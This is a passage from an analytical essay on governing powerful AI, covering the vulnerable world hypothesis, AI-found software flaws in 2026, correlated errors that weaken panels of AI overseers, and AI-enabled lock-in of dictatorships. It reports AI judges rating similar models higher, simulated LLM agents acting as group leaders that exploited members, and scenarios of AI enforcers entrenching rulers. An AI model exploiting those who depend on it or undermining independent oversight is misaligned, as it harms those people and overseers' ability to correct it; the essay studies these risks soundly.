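| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
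| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Each time the number of actors grows tenfold, defenders must cut the share of attacks they let through to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. With ten thousand actors, a defence that stops nine attacks in ten still leaves a catastrophe within a year more likely than not.

### Is there a black ball?

The first premise, that some technology would be a black ball, is very hard to test. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He calls the rival view, roughly that no such recipe will turn up, the Friendly World Hypothesis. An experiment can't settle which view is right, because the question covers all possible future technologies and trying out a recipe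 would be dangerous.

Nielsen held the friendly view for most of his life but now doubts it. He points out that powerful phenomena have often seemed absurd in advance. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. The example makes it easier to believe that a civilisation could be in danger without suspecting it, but it isn't evidence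 that ours is.

Doubt about whether the recipe exists greatly lowers the calculated risk when there are many actors. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that it exists, and that if it does, each actor's q is 1 per cent. The average q is still 0.1 per cent, and ten actors still give a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, but a thousand actors give 10 per cent instead of 63. The risk cannot exceed the probability that the recipe exists, however many actors there are. Someone who thinks a vulnerable world very unlikely can therefore accept the formula without concluding that many actors make catastrophe likely.

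### Is the draw blind?

The urn metaphor treats invention as a random draw. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that engineers develop technologies in steps that build on earlier ones. Researchers could therefore map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares the sceptic to a driver who despairs of a broken car because it has tens of thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows which groups of parts tend to fail.

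But mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation break down because of a black ball. The map might also be dangerous. Nielsen describes how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor gave a journalist hints about making a crude bomb from plutonium-oxide powder and hardware-shop materials. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. A good map of the black balls would contain such hints about all of them. Even if its makers kept it secret, someone would still have to keep everybody away from the dangerous branches, so the problem of enforcement would remain.

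Bostrom concedes part of the objection. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that some might be tied together, so that pulling out one drags out others. He needs something like this to be true, because nobody can selectively slow down dangerous technologies if their danger always comes as a surprise.

The strings can also support a much more optimistic argument. If every dangerous invention has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing faster could be safer, because people would spend less time exposed to the invention without its antidote. This argument has some force where the harm builds up slowly enough for people to respond. It is much weaker for a pathogen that spreads in weeks, since people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine as well as invent it.

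### Would a world authority lower the risk?

States have done most of the mass killing in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. Critics of Bostrom conclude that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. To keep control for centuries, it would have to crush dissent, and it would want the most powerful weapons and the most capable AI for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone who tried to break out. The critics add that governments don't always want to solve the problems they can solve. Many could tax pollution but subsidise fuel instead.

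The historical record is limited evidence here, because states have killed the most people partly because only states had the means, and Bostrom is asking what will happen when others have them too. A world government might also have prevented the wars of conquest, though not the killing in Cambodia. But the point about motives still holds, because Bostrom's solution to a Type 2a danger is to prohibit all states from using the technology destructively, which assumes an authority that wants to do this and will continue to want to.

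The amount of risk worth accepting from the authority depends on how great the risk is without it. Suppose its policing cuts everyone else's q from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. With ten actors, the authority makes catastrophe more likely overall if its own chance of causing one is more than about 1 per cent per year. With a thousand actors, the break-even point is about 63 per cent, so almost any authority would be an improvement. This explains a good deal of the disagreement, because people who picture a few frontier developers and people who picture thousands of amateurs with pathogens can agree on how dangerous governments are and still reach opposite conclusions.

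The calculation assumes that policing lowers q, but policing might raise q for some people. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule helps produce the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Resentment of a harsh authority is a plausible motive, although a novel is poor evidence for a social law. If an authority makes more enemies, it has more people to police, even if it polices very well.

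Nielsen asks whether surveillance could protect liberty while preventing disasters. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet abuses seem rarer than he would have predicted in 2000. He is encouraged that most surveillance agencies are badly designed, since few have much outside oversight or competition, or share the work among people with different motives. That may leave room for improvement. But Apple has competitors, courts can rule against it, and it has no police force, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a world authority with none of those limits would behave.

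### Defensive acceleration

A society could try to make attacks fail, rather than reduce n or watch everybody. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this idea "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers in biology, computer security, physical protection and the spread of information, without giving central authorities more power. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but Buterin adds that the defences should work without anyone having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

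He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus, and hospitals can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies away in two months, without any police force having to find the person who released the virus. The defence does not have to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each case causes fewer than one other. Suppose each case would normally cause three more, clean air halves that to 1.5, and 60 per cent of people then infect nobody. Each case would cause 0.6 others.

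Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack has the advantage, he expects either catastrophe or somebody who poses as the protector and stays in charge permanently. This is close to Bostrom's diagnosis. They differ mostly on whether people can shift the balance towards defence widely and soon enough.

Buterin finds the objection about time the most compelling. Building these defences might take decades, while his critics expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that, and nearly two of those years have passed. He would first use legal liability, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working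 unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week, and the permit would cover every chip or none. This would be a central off switch, even though three international bodies would share control of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that any delay to frontier AI can only be temporary, since eventually even a laptop will be able to run a superintelligence.

A deeper objection is that some attacks may always take fewer resources than any defence against them. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and that destruction could remain easier than defence even once technology has matured. Attackers can also choose the weakest target. If defenders secure software and water supplies but leave a gap in biosecurity, someone who wants to destroy civilisation will use a biological attack, and the other improvements hardly reduce the total risk.

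Someone also has to fund protective technology. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective technology profitable. He suggests, among other things, taxing AI companies for the harms they impose on others. A government would have to collect that tax, so even a decentralised defence may depend on a fairly capable state.

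### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security provides the best current evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws, which helps both. Through most of 2025, reported counts of AI-discovered flaws were in the single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which found more than 500 flaws. Its later model Mythos found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

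Defenders have made use of this. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, recounts that a startup called AISLE found 12 previously unknown flaws in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, which protects most encrypted internet traffic. Some dated from code written in the 1990s, and years of automated testing had missed them. AISLE has reported about 180 confirmed flaws across more than 30 projects since early 2025, and developers have fixed most of them.

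Fixing flaws as fast as they are now found is much harder. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used Mythos to search widely used software, and within a month they reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. Independent assessors found that 90.6 per cent of those they checked in open-source software were genuine. But a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported serious flaws, or 14 per cent. That count was taken soon after a sudden surge in reports, so it probably understates how many flaws developers eventually fixed.

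A patch protects only the people who install it. In November 2026 Google and its security firm Mandiant described an AI framework that, without human input, exploited flaws that already had patches (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If a fix reaches 99 per cent of a million machines, ten thousand remain vulnerable, and an AI agent can try them all with little effort.

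Incident responders are also in short supply. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies that had suffered AI-enabled attacks, and that the incident-response firms he rang for help were at capacity. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that companies with separate defences may all need the same outside help at once, a weakness that the formula omits.

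Using AI to find software flaws may well favour defenders in the long run, because a program's owner can search it before release, each flaw needs fixing only once, and one patch can serve every copy. For now, attackers benefit because old software stays in use for months or years. None of the attacks described here came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so they are evidence about the balance between attack and defence, not about the likelihood of catastrophe.

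An advantage in software also doesn't carry over to biology. Nobody can update eight billion immune systems overnight, and a pathogen, once released, spreads by copying itself. Air filters and quick vaccines could narrow that gap, but people have to install the filters and manufacture the vaccines, and AI has so far sped up physical work much less than coding.

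## The argument that independent centres survive each other's failures

Pluralists start from the mistakes of the people in charge. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every authority makes mistakes, including able and well-meaning ones.
2. Separate centres make different mistakes, so they seldom all fail at once.
3. The centres that have not failed can notice the damage and repair it.
4. People find good rules sooner when many places try different ones.

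If all four claims hold, a society with several decision-making centres should recover from errors that would ruin a society with only one. AI casts the most doubt on the claim that separate centres make different mistakes, because the centres may all rely on very similar models.

### Dispersed knowledge and parallel trials

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why even a clever and honest authority will go wrong. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half-empty. A planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them lumps together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everywhere else.

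Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them well. This concession matters for AI because whether a model can help someone design a pathogen is a scientific question, and one good laboratory could answer it for everybody. But only people at a particular hospital know how its tired nurses use the model on a night shift. A central authority might use AI to read the hospital's full records instead of a statistical summary, which would weaken Hayek's argument, but it would still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

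In his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott collected cases of planners who ignored local knowledge. In one, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop did very well, but the next did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott did not object to all planning. In his worst cases, the planners also had an authoritarian state behind them and faced a society too weak to resist, so nobody could stop them once the plan began to fail.

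Elinor Ostrom, in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, treated every change of rules as an experiment that may fail. She imagined a coast with several fisheries, where each new rule has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. A single agency for the whole coast has to try each rule everywhere at once, so one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each choose their own rules, all of them fail together only one time in a thousand. (Ostrom printed one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.)

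Parallel trials also find better rules sooner. Suppose a new rule has a 1 in 10 chance of being a clear improvement. Ten places that each try a different rule have a 65 per cent chance of finding one in the first round, while a single authority that tries one rule at a time needs ten rounds for the same chance. A central government could get much of this benefit by running different pilot schemes in different regions. Pluralists would reply that officials can cancel a pilot that embarrasses them, which is harder when the region answers to its own voters.

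Field studies give the argument some support. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* describes a comparison of 43 irrigation systems. All the government-run systems used land ownership alone to decide who could take water, while many farmer-run systems used other rules, such as a fee or membership of a local organisation. Fewer than 40 per cent of the systems that relied on land ownership alone had good maintenance and compliance, compared with over 90 per cent of the rest. This gap probably overstates how much the variety of rules helped, because governments often plan canals to serve more land than the water can reach, and farmers may manage to organise only where conditions are already favourable.

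Ostrom acknowledged that complete decentralisation has limits. Some communities never organise, some come under the control of a local boss, and some keep old rules because they are afraid to experiment. No community can manage a resource much larger than its own territory by itself. Her coastal example also depends on the fisheries being "relatively separable", so that a mistake in one does not affect the others. The harm from a badly designed AI tutoring scheme would stay within the community that adopted it, but a pathogen or a self-copying AI system can spread to others.

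Repair often needs a larger authority as well. In Maine, groups of lobster fishermen called harbour gangs decide who may fish from each harbour. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many areas were breaking the rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. By the late 1930s most people were complying and the stocks had recovered. Overlapping centres (the polycentric arrangement that Ostrom favoured) succeeded here, but the repair took about ten years and worked because some lobsters were left to rebuild the stocks.

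### When one cause disables every safeguard

Suppose three overseers examine new AI systems, and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of those systems, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a fifth of each overseer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a test they all use. That cause alone makes all three miss the same 2 per cent of dangerous systems. The remaining misses, about 8 per cent for each overseer, coincide only about 0.05 per cent of the time. The total is about 2 per cent, twenty times the figure for independent overseers.

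Adding more overseers of the same kind hardly helps with a common-cause failure. With ten of them, the chance that all miss a dangerous system is still 2 per cent, compared with one in ten billion if their failures were independent. Switching one of the three overseers to an unrelated test helps much more. Even if that test also misses 10 per cent of dangerous systems, the chance that all three fail drops to about 0.3 per cent. Three overseers who share a weakness still miss a dangerous system only a fifth as often as a single overseer does.

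Separate human institutions can share a weakness too. Courts, parliaments and audit offices all have to understand what they are checking. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited powers to govern. People would need to follow what it was doing to hold it to account, contest its decisions or correct it. Rost argues that if it were far more capable than them, these checks would weaken together. Something similar could happen under a human government whose AI was much better than anybody else's, since judges and legislators would both struggle to follow the AI's work.

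The physical supply chain is another shared cause of failure, because much of the industry depends on TSMC's factories, Nvidia's chips and a few cloud companies. If two models run in the same data centre, an outage, a security breach or a government order to the cloud company could stop both at once, though sharing a data centre doesn't make them give the same wrong answers. An overseer that rents from the same cloud as the system it watches could become unable to monitor that system during an emergency it is meant to handle.

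### The power to act and the power to stop

Having many independent centres helps when any one of them can stop a dangerous action, but does harm when any one of them can take that action. If three developers each wrongly decide to release a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. The table compares this rule, under which any one developer can release the system, with others. Its last column assumes that each decision-maker also wrongly rejects a safe system 10 per cent of the time.

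| Rule for releasing a system | Dangerous system released, independent errors | Dangerous system released, a fifth of errors shared | Safe system withheld, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can release it | 27% | 24% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Shared errors help slightly when anyone can act, as they did for the thousand companies running copies of one model.

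Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general model behind the second row, the unilateralist's curse that the hundred scientists illustrated. Each of N well-meaning agents estimates an action's true value, V, with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is no larger than x. If V is negative, an agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

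P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm.

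The curse has remedies that don't require a permanent central authority. Agents can set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 1. Agents can also hold a binding vote, as the hundred scientists could. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year produced guidelines. But these remedies work only if everybody complies. Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national laws may only shift the problem to countries, since the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it.

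Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case that is awkward for anyone who recommends conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that a fairer vote might have included the public, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is hard to apply, because the public can't vote on whether to reveal a secret without learning it. Pluralists also face a difficulty, because they want it to be easy for one person to expose a danger and hard for one person to create one, and sometimes a single act does both. In the late 1970s, for example, the staff of *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they believed that secrecy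 was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

Giving several centres the power to stop things can also cause paralysis. If ten centres each hold a veto, and each independently misuses it on 10 per cent of good proposals, about 65 per cent of good proposals fail. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the problem that arises when any centre can act alone, because the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

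Paralysis can also be dangerous, because somebody might veto switching off a harmful AI system. Requiring every overseer's consent to release a system, but letting any one of them order a shutdown, guards against dangerous systems both before and after release. But this rule also keeps some safe systems from being released and shuts down others for no good reason, which could do serious harm once hospitals or power grids depend on them.

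### Whether AI models make separate mistakes

If several overseers use AI in their work, their independence depends partly on whether different models fail on different problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

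Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They corrected for the fact that accurate models agree more often by chance, and compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so companies reusing their own models could not easily explain the trend. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise one company's AI with another's, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct.

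Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human readers as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of votes:

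9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. At this correlation, even a panel of a thousand models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Human readers were not fully independent either, and were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across the three collections of texts that Kohli used.

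These sentence puzzles are very different from safety inspections. But if the errors of the three overseers in the earlier example were as closely related as these models' errors, and a single shared cause explained the relationship, all three would miss the same dangerous system about 4 per cent of the time, forty times the rate for independent overseers.

Majority votes did no better on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7 per cent. A rule that let any one model raise the alarm would therefore still need someone to tell well-founded alarms from lucky guesses.

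Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement is excessive. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and Goel used, with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted. But the result also depended on which models they included. When they included only OpenAI's models, they found no unusual agreement among them, although those models probably share designs and training data. The agreement reappeared as they added other companies' models.

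The method infers which questions are hard from the models' own failures, so if every model in the group has the same blind spot, it classes the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened in the main dataset. Kohli's measure of difficulty partly avoids the problem because it is based on how much human readers disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main collection of texts.

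For oversight, this dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk. If three overseers all miss a dangerous system, they have failed together, whether they shared a blind spot or the case was hard for any model. A differently trained model would help with a shared blind spot, but a case that is hard for any model requires better models or a different method.

Researchers have a similar dispute about open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most answers called time a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request score as similar on this measure even when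 they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas scored above the level that the original study used as a sign of convergence. The models' answers did so two or three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues could make the models' answers more varied just by changing the instructions.

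The reason models resemble one another is unclear, because companies keep their training details private. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that systems built from the same pre-trained components tend to exclude the same people.

Institutions can also end up with the same model because each ministry or bank reasonably picks the best one available, and together they then lose the protection of making different mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that this can leave everyone worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative. The article also describes an experiment in which people became less alike when the payoffs rewarded them for differing,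 while language models stayed as similar as before. Overseers who tell their AI systems to search in different places should therefore check that the systems do so.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends shared algorithms against some of these worries, including the fear that they will shut the same people out everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. But competent firms should all reject a candidate who cannot do the job, so some of that gap may reflect good judgement.

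### AI agents that choose their own centres

Centres that start out separate may also merge, or lose their members to a rival. In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis studied this with AI agents in *The Delegation Dilemma*. Each agent could act alone or join a group and let its leader, called a centre, make the decisions. Running a group took 1 unit per round, whatever its size, split equally among the members. Each ordinary member also lost 0.6 units per round by giving up control. A centre could exploit its members by taking 0.4 units per round from each one it targeted. Agents could change groups only every five rounds, and at that point every exploited member had to leave.

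An agent alone pays the full 1 unit, while an ordinary member of a group of size m pays 1/m + 0.6. An agent therefore gains by joining only if the group has at least three members. The centre's incentives set an upper limit on group size. When a member leaves, the centre's share of the bill rises from 0.33 to 0.5 in a group of three, but only from 0.071 to 0.077 in a group of 14, so the centre of the larger group has little reason to keep its members. With the experiment's other settings, and if nobody replaces the member who left, the risk of losing members deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven. Placing all 30 agents in groups of three to seven requires at least five centres.

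The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, and 20 periods of five rounds. Five began with every agent under one centre and five with every agent independent. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of three to seven members coexisted. This happened in every simulation, but never for more than ten periods in a row. Low costs drew agents into larger groups, some with as many as 14 members. When the centres then exploited them, members left and new groups formed.

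Plurality kept returning, but ordinary members gained little from it. In the simulations that began with independent agents, the centres took 92 per cent of the total gains from sharing costs. In those that began with one centre, they took 104 per cent, so the other members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. The threat of leaving was weak because centres could often replace the members they lost. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, was given 1,988 of the same decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol started new exploitation in 42 per cent of them, against 32 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations focused on how soon other agents would replace members that left, though such explanations may not reveal what drove its choices.

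Some of the cycling came from the rules. Agents who had left a group regained the option to rejoin it with probability one half before each later choice, which the researchers added so that groups would not break up for good. More importantly, the rules also favoured plurality because exploited members always found out and always got away, and no centre could attack a rival or stop a new one from forming. A government or company that wanted to end plurality would try to change those rules.

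## What happens if the central authority is bad or mistaken

The case for a single authority assumes that it would use its power reasonably well and that somebody could correct it when it did not. Either assumption can partly make up for the failure of the other, because an authority that governs well needs little correction, and others can limit the harm from a bad one if they are able to remove it. The worst case is an authority that governs badly and that nobody can correct or remove.

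The economist Bryan Caplan examined this case in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The totalitarian states of the twentieth century tried to remake their subjects' beliefs and habits, and killed over 100 million civilians. None of the main ones stayed totalitarian for long. The world has little to fear from another if they were bound to fail, but if they were merely unlucky, a future one that learned from their mistakes might last indefinitely.

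### Why past dictatorships ended

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Revolt mattered surprisingly little, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

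In Caplan's account, succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who won power after Mao's death, let Chinese farming become private in practice. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, chose Mikhail Gorbachev, and the state collapsed six years after he began his moderate reforms.

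Caplan thinks the new leaders softened largely because other countries existed. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from foreigners and may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk.

A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in some other way, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Good Authority reports that coups followed 6 per cent of the deaths and 32 per cent of the other exits. Part of the gap is to be expected, since leaders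 who fall to a coup or a civil war were already in trouble. A researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023) that even dictatorships built around one man outlive him about 80 per cent of the time.

These findings fit Caplan's account better than they first appear to. The Communist parties also survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but they became much less murderous. When an autocracy does fall, another often replaces it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, found that about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another.

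### How AI could remove each cause

*AI-enabled coups* warns that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would no longer depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, so strikes, mutinies and revolts would lose most of their power.

Death and succession would be harder to abolish, but Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes several ways to do so. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies in many places. If anyone suspected that later versions had drifted, the original could be reloaded to check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A ruler might also stop ageing, or leave behind an AI that closely imitates him. With such imitations, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of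 himself.

A ruler could also design his subjects. After human-level AI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted. A population designed to support the regime would do so sincerely, so the ruler would need no secret police, and popular approval would no longer be evidence of good government. Finally, people might learn to edit their own beliefs, and a ruler could then make himself unable to lose faith in his ideology, as later Soviet leaders did.

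Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make dictatorships last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, while the main danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics inside the party. If he is right, AI that can tell whether an official is sincere would prolong a dictatorship more than AI that watches crowds.

Caplan's greatest fear was a world government, because it would have no foreign rivals. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would never see a better way of life elsewhere. When Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one, Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy. He worried about what it might become with no free country outside it.

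Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. These are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. He also thought that no country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the rest.

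Lock-in of this kind requires AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it, which nobody can yet guarantee. But if the AI enforcing the constitution drifted from those goals, its subjects would not necessarily be freed, because it might still control them in pursuit of different goals.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

An authority can do enormous harm by mistake. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved 30 million people. Caplan explains that people in such regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, because a warning of disaster sounds like dissent. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because a ruler who has made many enemies has more to lose if he falls and so prefers loyal advisers to able ones.

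Dictatorships can still deal well with a danger they take seriously, if money and force are enough to meet it. Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the economy. An AI adviser with no career to protect might also tell a dictator things his ministers would not, if he wanted to hear them.

### Does secure power corrupt people or improve them?

Opponents of a single AI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who hope to do good with it. Power could plausibly have this effect. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can refuse to work with them, criticise them or vote them out. Someone who no longer needs other people escapes these pressures. Great power also attracts people who crave it, and the wrong person could take over even a well-run project. Some opponents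 would object even to a kind ruler, because everyone else would depend on his goodwill.

Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, takes nearly the opposite view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) He expects that the first such systems may well obey one person or a small group, and argues that this could turn out well:

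1. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others.
2. Circumstances shape character, and fear and competition make people worse.
3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
4. Over decades or centuries, with an honest and extremely able adviser, he would probably become wiser and kinder.

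Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. He does not call this safe, and he would rather nobody built such AI until people understand it better. But he thinks giving many people AI that can invent weapons and improve itself would be even more dangerous.

Herd's evidence is that past rulers mostly hurt people for practical reasons. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. Other disasters came from ignorance. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in the following years. An obedient superintelligence would remove both the need for plunder and the ignorance. The evidence is thin, though. Herd writes that everything he knows about late serfdom came from asking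 two AI models.

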